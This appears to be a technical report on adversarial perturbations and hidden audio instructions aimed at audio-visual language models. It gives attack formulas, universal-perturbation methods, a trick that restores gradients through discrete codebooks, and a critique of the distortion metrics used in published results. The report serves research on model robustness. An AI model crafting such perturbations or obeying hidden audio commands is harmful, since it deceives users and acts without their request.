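# Adversarial audio and video inputs to multimodal language models, and whether the models notice

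## How sound and video reach a language model, and where an attacker can interfere

An audio-visual language model takes sound, video and text together and answers in text or speech. An audio-language model takes sound and text but no video. People give these models recordings and ask what happens in them. The recordings often come from strangers, through web pages, chat messages or meetings, and anyone who handles a recording on the way can change it. A manipulated input is any sound or video that someone has altered, replaced or removed before it reaches the model. The change can be crude, such as laying the sound of one scene over the video of another. It can also be an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the signal, found by optimisation, that makes the model fail.

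### One clip, from microphone to answer

A ten-second clip of a man playing a guitar, with the question "What instrument is playing?", can serve as an example input to VideoLLaMA 2, a model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. The model is old by now, but it is a convenient choice because *VideoLLaMA 2* (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, 2024) documents its construction part by part, and *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main target for attacks on the audio track.

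The microphone delivers a waveform, a list of numbers for the air pressure at successive instants. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate in speech recognition, ten seconds of sound is 160,000 numbers. The model first converts these into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands over time. A plucked string shows up as a stack of lines, the note and its overtones, which begin abruptly and fade. A network called an encoder then turns the sound into vectors the language model can use. Video frames also go through an encoder. VideoLLaMA 2 uses an encoder named BEATs for sound.

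The model uses only a few of a video clip's frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 300 frames in ten seconds, and the model samples 8 or 16 of them at even intervals and resizes each to 336 by 336 pixels. The image encoder, CLIP, processes each frame separately, dividing it into a 24 by 24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. It produces one vector per square, so eight frames yield 4,608 vectors. A block of convolution layers then merges neighbouring vectors in space and time until 576 remain.

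These vectors still do not fit the language model, which expects the kind of vector it uses for words. An adapter, a small trained network between encoder and language model, does the conversion. For sound, VideoLLaMA 2 uses two linear layers. Designs differ here. The predecessor model, as *Video-LLaMA* (2023) describes it, cut the sound into two-second pieces and condensed them with a larger adapter called a Q-Former. *Audio-Visual LLM for Video Understanding* (2023) pools the picture vectors, so that T frames of N patches cost the language model T + N tokens instead of T × N. (A token is one unit of the sequence that a language model works on, usually a word or part of a word.)

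The language model now has a single sequence of tokens from the sound, the pictures and the question. In VideoLLaMA 2, this is the first stage that combines sound and pictures. Neither encoder has access to the other's signal, so no earlier stage can compare the guitar on the screen with the guitar on the soundtrack.

The model combines the audio, video and text tokens through attention. At each layer, for every position in the sequence, it scores how relevant each earlier position is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the contents of those positions in these proportions. The position that produces the answer therefore draws on all three sources. Because the weights add up to one, more weight on the audio tokens leaves less for everything else, so changing only the sound can alter how much the model uses the pictures.

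After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For the clip, it might give "guitar" 0.80, "banjo" 0.10 and split the rest among thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). The next token in the answer is either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to one, and the model has no separate output for reporting that a recording is damaged, so it can only express doubt with tokens from the same vocabulary.

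Cheng and colleagues also don't describe a training step meant to teach the model to doubt its input. They trained it to reproduce reference texts for captioning, classification, question answering and instruction following. When a training video had no soundtrack, they filled the waveform with zeros and used the video like any other.

### Computing a perturbation

Training a network uses the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse). For each weight in the network, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and training moves the weight the other way. An attacker can apply the same method to the input by holding the weights fixed and computing how the loss responds to each number in the input.

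Write $x$ for the original waveform and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The attacker sets a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the limit on how large the change may be; here no sample may move by more than $\varepsilon$. With $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, the standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out in this form, rewritten here for $\delta$:

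$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta_t,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The procedure repeatedly moves every sample by a step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, then projects the result back into the budget by cutting any change larger than $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon$. It is called "descent" even though the loss rises, because it descends on the negative of the loss. For the guitar clip, if the probability of "guitar" falls from 0.80 to 0.05, the usual loss, $-\log p$, rises from about 0.2 to 3.0.

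Suppose an attacker takes one step against a toy classifier that multiplies four inputs, $x = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.3)$, by the weights $w = (2, -3, 1, -2)$ and adds the results. A positive total means "guitar" and a negative one means "violin". The total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is "guitar". To reduce the total, the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. A step of 0.08 gives $\delta = (-0.08, +0.08, -0.08, +0.08)$, but the budget is 0.05, so the projection trims each change to a magnitude of 0.05. The altered input is $(0.45,\ 0.25,\ 0.35,\ 0.35)$, and its total is 0.90 − 0.75 + 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.2, which changes the answer to "violin".

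Most changes of the same size would have failed. Of the sixteen ways to move each of four inputs up or down by 0.05, only two make the total negative.

The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the total by up to $\varepsilon m n$. One second of sound has 16,000 samples. If every weight has size 1 and the budget per sample is 0.001, the aligned perturbation moves the total by 16, whereas random signs of the same size typically move it by about 0.13, since most of the changes cancel. An audio-visual language model is not linear, and the gradient describes it only locally, so attackers take many small steps instead of one.

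Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the claim is only a reasonable guess for a model with several encoders and billions of weights, and a failed attack on such a model is weak evidence that it is safe.

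### Discrete tokens and the blocked gradient

All this assumes that the gradient can travel back from the answer to the waveform, through the language model, the adapter, the encoder and the spectrogram. That depends on how the designers connected sound to text. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 audio-language models by this choice. Nine pass continuous features through an adapter, as VideoLLaMA 2 does for its sound, three use discrete tokens, and one, Kimi-Audio, uses both.

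A discrete-token model has a codebook, a fixed list of reference vectors. It matches each vector from the encoder to the nearest entry and passes only that entry's number to the language model, which looks it up as it would a word. For example, if a codebook has just two entries, at 0.2 and 0.6, an encoder output of 0.30 maps to the first entry. Raising the output to 0.35 doesn't change the entry, so nothing downstream changes and the gradient is zero. At 0.41, the nearest entry is the second one, so the number passed on changes abruptly. The gradient is zero on both sides of this jump, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the waveform.

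This obstructs the calculation without removing the weakness. Chen and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a soft one while computing gradients, making the model's input a blend of all entries, weighted toward the nearest. Unlike the hard choice, this blend responds to small changes. They kept the hard choice in the forward pass, so the attack was tested against the real system. With this method, they attacked two of the discrete models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, about as successfully as the continuous ones. The third, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant, which they attribute to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two. That explanation is plausible but based on one model, and a coarse codebook presumably also discards detail that honest users need.

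### Where the attacker pushes, and with what knowledge

The loss in the formula doesn't have to involve the final answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes these models as a chain of encoding, fusing and decoding, and treats each step as a place to attack. Hussain and colleagues tried attacks on different parts of the model while altering only the waveform of the soundtrack. One of their objectives lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another makes the audio encoder's output for the altered sound point away from its output for the original. Others reduce attention to the video tokens, increase attention to the audio tokens, scramble the attention, or disturb the vectors inside the language model's layers.

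An attacker could pursue the encoder objective with only the encoder, without the question or the language model. Developers often build on public encoders, which an attacker can download. Cheng and colleagues kept CLIP frozen throughout training, so anyone who downloads the same version has an exact copy of VideoLLaMA 2's video encoder. They retrained BEATs, the audio encoder, so the public version only approximates the one in VideoLLaMA 2.

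In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights, which projected gradient descent requires in its basic form. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and either sends many queries to see how the output changes, or computes the perturbation on another model and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest assume partial or mixed access. Although 58 of the 65 involve images or video, only 4 specifically target video, and only 9 involve audio.

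Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer, such as "violin", "drums" or "a dog" for the guitar clip. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular output, such as a sentence containing a link the attacker chose. The targeted attacker replaces $y$ in the formula with the desired output and takes steps that lower the loss.

Research on adversarial inputs began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" after finding that barely visible changes made the image classifier AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich", and that many such examples also fooled networks trained separately. Goodfellow and colleagues then attributed these errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour and introduced a fast one-step attack. Targeted attacks on speech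 took longer, because there are far more possible transcripts than image labels. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, steered a speech classifier to chosen labels 87% of the time without access to its weights. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, then made the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as whole phrases of their choosing. With full access to the weights, they succeeded for all ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings, but they fed the files directly to the program rather than playing them through a loudspeaker. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid such changes beneath louder sounds and, separately, made perturbations that survived simulated room acoustics. Attacks on multimodal language models came later, and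 account for three of the 25 adversarial attacks listed in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

Carlini and Wagner had little interest in untargeted attacks, which aim for any error rather than a chosen one, since a misspelt word in a transcript gains an attacker nothing. These attacks matter more when a model answers questions about audio, because the user may act on a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong instrument.

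### Two questions

This report asks whether an attacker can mislead the model and whether the model notices. For a user, noticing means that the model signals doubt or declines to answer. Early results with images were discouraging on the second question. On one test of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

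Attack success rate, the usual measure for attacks on sound and video, doesn't show whether the model noticed anything wrong. It is the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes. If a model correctly identifies a guitar before the attack, then under the formula that Hussain and colleagues use, "banjo" and "I can't tell, the sound seems distorted" would both count as successes for the attacker. Attack studies seldom separate these two kinds of response. Studies of abstention record when a model declines to answer, but they mostly test swapped or missing tracks and seldom optimised perturbations. A model that flags a violin soundtrack over a guitarist may still answer "banjo" to a perturbed guitar clip without expressing doubt.

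## What counts as a manipulated input

A video of a guitarist with a violin soundtrack laid over it and a perturbed recording of the guitar are both manipulated inputs, but a model should respond to them differently. If a user asks "What instrument is playing?" about the perturbed recording, the model should still answer "guitar", because a person who watched and listened would. With the violin soundtrack, the pictures and the sound support different answers, and a good response points that out. What a manipulation leaves in the clip therefore matters, along with who made it and what that person controls.

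### Who acts, what they control, and what remains

Some damage to a clip is unintentional, such as wind blowing across the microphone, echo from a tiled room, or compression by a phone. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "environmental robustness" for a model's stability under noise, reverberation and channel distortion, and "adversarial robustness" for its resistance to deliberately built perturbations.

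An adversarial perturbation may sound like ordinary noise and be no larger, but it has been optimised to make the model err. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares a universal perturbation, one that works on many inputs, with random noise of the same maximum size. When that maximum was 100 (presumably on the 16-bit scale, which runs to 32,767), the universal perturbation had a success rate of 65%, and random noise did far worse.

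Replacing or removing an audio or video track takes no calculation and no access to a model. Only some questions can still be answered afterward. If someone mutes a guitar clip, the pictures still show a guitar, but nobody can tell whether it is in tune.

An instruction hidden in a recording is meant to make the model do something the user never asked for. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes audio that triggers commands such as "Change my calendar event", as well as background noise that only makes the answers worse. The instruction can be ordinary speech mixed in quietly, or an optimised sound that people hear as noise. The optimised sound is also an adversarial perturbation, since "hidden instruction" describes the aim of an attack and "adversarial perturbation" describes its method.

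People who make synthetic media usually want to fool other people. Suppose someone clones a company director's voice and uses it to order a bank transfer. A model that transcribes the order correctly has made no error, because the words are in the file. The deception can be detected only by asking who spoke. Luo and colleagues therefore treat detecting synthetic, converted or replayed speech as authentication, separate from robustness.

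| Kind | Who acts | What they control | Is the needed information still there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural corruption | Nobody with an interest in the answer | Nothing chosen for its effect on the answer | Usually, until noise or compression buries it |
| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker who computes against a model | Many small changes to the signal, within a budget | Usually, if the budget is small |
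| Mismatched sound and video | An editor, a prankster or a test designer | One whole track | Perhaps in one track, with the other contradicting it |
| Missing track | The same people, or a faulty upload | Whether a track is present | Only if the other track is enough |
| Hidden instruction | Someone who wants the model to act | Words or sounds that the model treats as a command | Usually, since the attacker has no need to remove it |
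| Synthetic media | Someone who wants to deceive people | Potentially the whole recording | For what the clip shows, yes; for whether it happened, often not |

Backdoor attacks are hard to place in this table. In Wen and colleagues' definition, the attacker poisons part of the training data so that a trigger, such as a clip of background music, later produces a chosen output. A recording that contains the trigger is a manipulated input, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker put into the model beforehand.

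### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Attack papers define an adversarial input relative to a particular model. Wen and colleagues require that the alteration stay within a limit $\epsilon$, that people be unable to tell the altered recording from the original, and that the model's output change. A sound that changes one model's output but not another's is adversarial only for the first.

*AVTRUSTBENCH* (Chowdhury, Nag and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial" for tests that involve no optimisation. Its "Adversarial attack" suite has four tasks. Two leave the clip unchanged and alter the multiple-choice list, either by leaving out the correct option or by offering only irrelevant ones. The other two replace a track, so that, for example, a man unboxes a parcel to the sound of a guitar, or a fire engine appears to the sound of waves and gulls.

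So half of the suite contains no manipulated sound or video. Chowdhury and colleagues put the benchmark's tests with a missing track in a separate suite on "modality-specific dependency", although deleting a soundtrack interferes with a clip at least as much as swapping it. That separate suite uses only questions that need both tracks, such as whether the violin on the right is louder than the drum in the middle.

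The two usages also lead to opposite scoring. When no option fits, Chowdhury and colleagues count "None of the above" as correct. Under the attack success rate that Hussain and colleagues use, any change from the original correct answer counts as a success for the attacker. A model that chose "None of the above" whenever someone had altered the sound would get full marks on the mismatched-audio task and have an attack success rate of 100%. A low score for "adversarial" robustness can therefore mean that a model answers when it shouldn't or that an attacker can change its answers, and a model can have either weakness without the other.

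### How large the change is

The usual perturbation budget caps the change to any single sample, which makes it a poor measure of a perturbation's overall size. Changing one sample of a ten-second clip by $\varepsilon$ reaches the same cap as changing all 160,000 samples by $\varepsilon$, although the second perturbation has 160,000 times the energy. The cap also does not depend on the recording, even though a change of 0.01 may be inaudible during a drum solo and noticeable in a pause.

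A high limit hardly restricts how much an input can be changed. Hussain and colleagues tried limits from 0.3 to 1.0, on a scale where 1.0 is the largest value a sample can take. Even 0.3 is about a hundred times the limit of 100 in the speech-recognition experiment, if that figure refers to 16-bit samples.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the change with the recording it sits in:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{energy of the original}}{\text{energy of the change}}$$

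The ratio of the original's energy to the change's energy is given in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the original has 100 times the energy of the change, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Below 0 dB, the change has more energy than the original.

Plain SNR misfires when only the volume changes. Turn the guitar clip up by half, and the difference from the original is a half-strength copy of it, with a quarter of its energy. That gives an SNR of 6 dB, although the listener hears the same music a little louder. The scale-invariant version, SI-SNR, removes this effect. After centring both signals on zero, it takes the multiple of the original $x$ that best fits the altered signal $\hat{x}$, and treats only the remainder as noise:

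$$x_{\text{target}} = \frac{\langle \hat{x}, x \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x, \qquad e = \hat{x} - x_{\text{target}}, \qquad \text{SI-SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Two of the attacks by Hussain and colleagues have SI-SNRs of −1.77 dB and −6.23 dB. To convert these into energy ratios, drop the minus sign, divide by ten, and raise ten to the result:

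$$10^{0.177} \approx 1.5, \qquad 10^{0.623} \approx 4.2$$

Assuming the perturbation is unrelated to the music's waveform, it carries about 1.5 times the music's energy in one attack and about 4.2 times in the other. Amplitude grows as the square root of energy, so the amplitude ratios are about 1.2 and 2. By the common rule of thumb that a ten-decibel increase sounds twice as loud, the stronger perturbation would seem roughly one and a half times as loud as the music.

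The abstract of the published version by Hussain and colleagues lists an SI-SNR of 0 dB or more under "low perceptual distortions". At 0 dB, half of the energy in the file comes from the perturbation, which is hard to reconcile with the word "imperceptible".

A low SI-SNR doesn't strictly prove that people can hear a change. A pure 1,000 Hz tone sounds identical when delayed by a quarter of a millisecond, yet the shifted wave no longer correlates with the original, so the SI-SNR falls without limit. This exception doesn't apply to the attack by Hussain and colleagues. They add the same ten-second perturbation to every clip, repeating it for longer clips, and one fixed sound can't be a shifted copy of thousands of different recordings. Unless most of its energy lies below the range of human hearing, a perturbation stronger than the music is almost certainly audible. The researchers note that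 a negative value means the perturbation dominates, but that the original may still be audible. This suggests that people could still recognise the guitar, not that they would fail to hear the perturbation.

### Whether people can hear it

The case for low distortion therefore relies on LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), where zero means no difference. The attack at −1.77 dB has an LPIPS of 0.08, and the one at −6.23 dB has 0.14. LPIPS is a measure for images. *ItDPDM* (2025), which presents a generator of both images and sound, uses LPIPS for the images and spectral measures for the sound.

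Hussain and colleagues apply it to sound by drawing the spectrogram on a logarithmic energy scale and treating it as a grey picture. They pass the pictures of the original and altered sound, $S$ and $\tilde{S}$, through an image network (AlexNet or VGG) and compare the activations inside it:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(S)_{hw} - \phi_l(\tilde{S})_{hw}\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

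Here $\phi_l$ denotes the activations at layer $l$, which form an $H_l \times W_l$ grid. The LPIPS weights $w_l$ were fitted to people's judgements of image patches.

A small LPIPS value means that the two charts are similar as measured by a network for photographs, but a listener may still hear a clear difference. For example, raising the A above middle C by a semitone moves the note up by roughly one row in a chart of 128 rows. That shift may barely affect the LPIPS value, while most listeners would notice it at once. Hussain and colleagues used no human annotations, so a value of 0.08 doesn't correspond to any known chance that a listener notices something. Their own figures also give reason to doubt that a small value means a change is hard to hear, since the attack with an LPIPS of 0.08 adds more energy than the original signal has.

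Some measures from image research may also work for sound. *What You Hear Is What You See* (2023) applies two other image measures to sound: MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales, and NLPD, which imitates a kind of normalisation found in both vision and hearing. *The Effect of Perceptual Metrics on Music Representation Learning for Genre Classification* (2024) reports that both agree well with people's ratings of audio quality when computed on spectrograms. This makes it plausible that LPIPS could be validated for sound too, but it would still need to be tested on perturbations of the relevant kind.

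Measures designed for sound don't necessarily match what listeners hear. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare music clips with altered versions. In one test, listeners rated 18,000 pairs on a scale from identical to dissimilar. In another, they heard two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. The rank correlation between signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the listeners' judgements was 0.18 for the ratings and 0.26 for the choices, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The best existing measure reached 0.44 on the choices. Liu and colleagues reached 0.65 with their own measure, based on a network they trained to represent a clip and its altered version similarly.

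These results are weaker evidence against SNR than they look. The alterations were noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and dynamic compression, and none were optimised against a model. A slight change of speed gives a very low SNR because the waves no longer line up, even if the music sounds much the same. SNR should work better when all the changes are added sounds, but it still doesn't account for masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and frequency. Two perturbations with the same SNR can differ greatly in audibility if the guitar's notes mask one and the other falls in the gaps between them.

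The results of listening tests depend on what the experimenters ask. In a common format called MUSHRA, people rate several versions of a clip, including an unmarked copy of the original and a deliberately poor version. *Dompteur* (2021) uses it to measure whether listeners detect any difference and how strong it seems. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), attackers shaped perturbations to stay below hearing thresholds, but listeners still usually rated the original higher. One exception was a birdsong recording, in which people could barely perceive the difference. Qin and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips were identical. For perturbations built to survive room acoustics, listeners judged the altered clip different from the original 95% of the time, and masking lowered this only to 71%.

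Side-by-side comparison is a strict test, and users rarely have the original recording. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) therefore also includes tasks in which participants judge whether a single recording contains unusual noise, artefacts or manipulations, and transcribe what they hear. A perturbation that listeners notice when comparing it with the original can still pass as an ordinary poor recording, which is enough for an attacker who wants to deceive a casual listener.

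### Cases that strain the definitions

If a song was playing in a café while someone filmed, the music is natural corruption, however badly it interferes. If an editor adds the same song afterwards to set a mood, the clip is a manipulated input but contains no adversarial perturbation. An attacker can also use music. Wen and colleagues list an attack called Adv-Music on a commercial wake-word detector, the part of a voice assistant that reacts to its name. All three files could have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so that measure can't distinguish them. A practical check is to replace the music with another song at the same volume. If the model keeps failing, the music is probably just drowning out the evidence. If the errors stop, something about the original track caused them. This is the expected result for an optimised sound, but an unlucky choice of song could produce it too.

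A dubbed film is a manipulated input because someone has replaced the voices. It isn't a mismatched one, because the new voices belong to the scene, even if they don't fit the lips. What a model should do depends on the question. It can answer "What does she tell him?" from the translated dialogue, and declining would be a false abstention, a failure to answer an answerable question. If asked which language the actress spoke on set, it should notice that the soundtrack doesn't show this. A rule that treats every disagreement between lips and voice as suspicious would reject many ordinary dubbed films.

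When a video platform re-encodes a clip, its software changes almost every sample and pixel, so the result technically meets the definition of a manipulated input. It makes more sense to count it as natural corruption, because nobody chose the changes for their effect on a model's answer, and treating every re-encoded file as suspect would leave a model with little usable video. The SNR can also be misleading here. It can be poor even when nobody hears a difference, because compression software tries to put its errors where louder sounds mask them and may shift the soundtrack by a few milliseconds. Heavy compression is more serious because it can blur away the detail needed to answer the question.

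Wen and colleagues list AdvReverb, an attack that crafts natural-sounding reverberation to make a speech model fail. Their formal definition would exclude it if people can tell the echoing clip from the dry one. But the attacker chooses the echo for its effect on the model, so it is an adversarial perturbation if that term means a change found by optimisation. Audibility is better treated as a separate property. Listeners may hear the echo clearly and still have no reason to suspect an attack, because ordinary rooms echo too. A limit on how much each audio sample can change is also of little use here, since even harmless reverberation can alter a waveform drastically.

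## Perturbed sound that makes a model answer wrongly

Hussain and colleagues computed a ten-second sound that changed 96% of VideoLLaMA 2's correct answers on one test when they mixed it into the soundtracks, leaving the video and the questions unchanged. Their preprint covers three models (VideoLLaMA 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni), but nearly all the detailed results concern VideoLLaMA 2. In the version that appeared in July 2026, they tested four models and report that the attacks still worked with simulated room echo.

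### One sound for every clip

Hussain and colleagues trained a universal perturbation, which can be added to any recording instead of being computed afresh for each one, and tested it on clips not used in training. They started from a recording of ringing bells because they found that this made the perturbation sound more natural when played alone. They then used projected gradient descent, with a different training clip at each step and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each audio sample in the perturbation. Changes that help the attack on many clips build up over training, while the rest tend to cancel out.

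A run took 20 to 25 hours on a graphics processor. After that, the attacker only needs to mix two sounds, without access to the model or knowledge of the question. This would suit someone who wants to interfere with a live stream.

### Six objectives

The researchers tried six loss functions for the optimiser to minimise. The most direct is the log-probability of the correct answer. Computing it requires the whole model, as well as questions and correct answers for the training clips.

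The encoder objective needs no questions or answers. Write $E_i(x)$ for the $i$-th of the $N$ vectors that the model computes from the sound $x$. The objective is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the original and the altered sound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_i(x) \cdot E_i(x+\delta)}{\lVert E_i(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_i(x+\delta) \rVert}$$

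Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Hussain and colleagues use the adapter's output vectors, so an attacker who copies their method exactly needs the adapter as well as the encoder.

The attention objectives work inside the language model. Let $A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in layer $l$ and head $h$ (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer). With $T_v$ for the positions of the video tokens and $T_a$ for those of the audio tokens, the total attention to each is

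$$S_v(\delta) = \sum_{l,h,i} \sum_{j \in T_v} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}, \qquad S_a(\delta) = \sum_{l,h,i} \sum_{j \in T_a} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

One objective lowers $S_v$, and another lowers $-S_a$, which raises attention to the sound. To scramble attention, the researchers draw a random pattern $\tilde{A}$ at each step and reduce its divergence from the real one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}(\delta) = \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^{(l,h)}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{A}^{(l,h)})\Big)$$

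The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and softmax turns attention scores into weights. The remaining objective applies the cosine formula to the vectors inside the language model's 28 layers.

A combined attack adds all six objectives with equal weights, but they probably don't have equal influence, and one or two may dominate. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, whereas the attention sums run over every layer, head and position. In the separate runs, the researchers had to rescale gradients by factors from 0.00001 to 10,000, depending on the objective.

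### Results on VideoLLaMA 2

The main benchmark, AVQA, has about 57,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday scenes. Music-AVQA has short-answer questions about musical performances. AVSD shows people doing everyday activities at home. The model writes a description, and a separate language model compares it with reference texts and marks it correct or incorrect. An attack on AVSD succeeds if the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

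The researchers trained each perturbation on AVQA clips for 150 passes. They tested it on 2,000 questions each from AVQA and Music-AVQA and on the whole AVSD validation set. They also added it to audiobook recordings and had Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribe them. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates in percent.

| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | SI-SNR (dB) | Rise in Whisper's word error rate (points) |
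| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 | 49.1 |
| Change the encoder's output | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 | 95.9 |
| Raise attention to audio | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| Lower attention to video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 | 10.0 |
| Scramble attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| Change the inner vectors | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
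| Lower the correct answer's probability | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 | 97.2 |

On AVQA, the combined attack cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, and the encoder attack cut it to 11.0%, but neither perturbation is quiet. Among the attacks that meet the distortion limits stated in the paper's abstract (an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above zero), the one that raises attention to audio has the highest success rate, at 56%.

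Hussain and colleagues conclude that encoder attacks are the most successful, but the ranking depends heavily on the training run. The answer-probability objective comes last in the table, where it was trained for 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips. In a longer run of 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips, it reached a 93.15% success rate, higher than the encoder objective's. A shorter run of 200,000 steps on 1,000 clips still reached 64%, so the run in the table looks unlucky. The researchers also found that success rates were sensitive to the random starting point.

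Results with the encoder objective also varied. When the researchers let it run until it stopped improving, it reached 49.2% with a budget of 0.3, 51.9% with 0.7 and 73.5% with 1.0, all below the 89% in the table. Any perturbation that fits within 0.3 also fits within 0.7, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, and the uneven results must come from the search. The encoder objective seems to produce a strong attack faster, but these runs don't establish that the final attack is stronger.

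The attack's success depended on which of the language model's layers the attention or inner-vector objective targeted. Raising attention to audio in layers 1 to 10 changed 39.75% of correct answers, while raising it in layers 19 to 28 changed only 2.04%. Changing the inner vectors in the early layers changed 32.85%, compared with 2.62% in the late layers. Lowering attention to video worked best in the middle layers, at 27.92%. Hussain and colleagues write that targeting all layers increases success substantially, but this was true only for audio attention. For the other two objectives, targeting all 28 layers did worse than targeting the best subset, at 18.72% and 15.13%.

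Two of the weaker results are also doubtful because the preprint's figures for them conflict. If lowering attention to video changed 18.72% of the correct answers, accuracy could be at most 82.1%, even if every previously wrong answer became right. But the preprint's accuracy table lists 92.0%. The figures for scrambled attention conflict in the same way, while those for the combined and encoder attacks are consistent.

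### The same perturbation on other recordings

The perturbation is meant to be universal, but it changed 96% of the correct answers on AVQA and only 14% on Music-AVQA. Even 14% overstates the harm. Clean accuracy on Music-AVQA was 80.7%, so changing 13.8% of the correct answers should have lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. It fell by only about 6, to 75.0%, so wrong answers to roughly 5% of the questions must have become right. A perturbation that changes uncertain answers, whether right or wrong, would produce this pattern.

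When trained on Music-AVQA, the encoder attack changed 89.07% of VideoLLaMA 2's correct answers on that dataset but only 2.30% on AVQA, so the model isn't generally safer on music. The researchers attribute the difference to the datasets' different acoustics, which is plausible because the encoder objective uses only sound. Someone who wants to disrupt arbitrary recordings would presumably have to train on a mixture, and these experiments don't show how much weaker that would make the attack.

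Every perturbation trained on AVQA changed 42% to 59% of the verdicts on AVSD, even those that barely affected results on AVQA. Small changes in wording may be enough to change the judge's verdict. Some perturbations trained on Music-AVQA changed as few as 22% of the verdicts, so wording alone probably accounts for changes in no more than 22%.

### Wrong options or unusable answers

A score of 3.9% is worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four options and 10% even with ten. A model that simply couldn't use the audio could still guess, and it would still have the pictures. So the perturbation must either lead the model to wrong options or make it produce something that matches no option.

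A user can tell that something has gone wrong if the model answers with nonsense or admits doubt, but not if it confidently answers "violin". The preprint's appendices include neither sample answers under attack nor a count of answers outside the options. Confidence stayed high, but that doesn't show the answers were meaningful, because a model can also be confident in a meaningless phrase.

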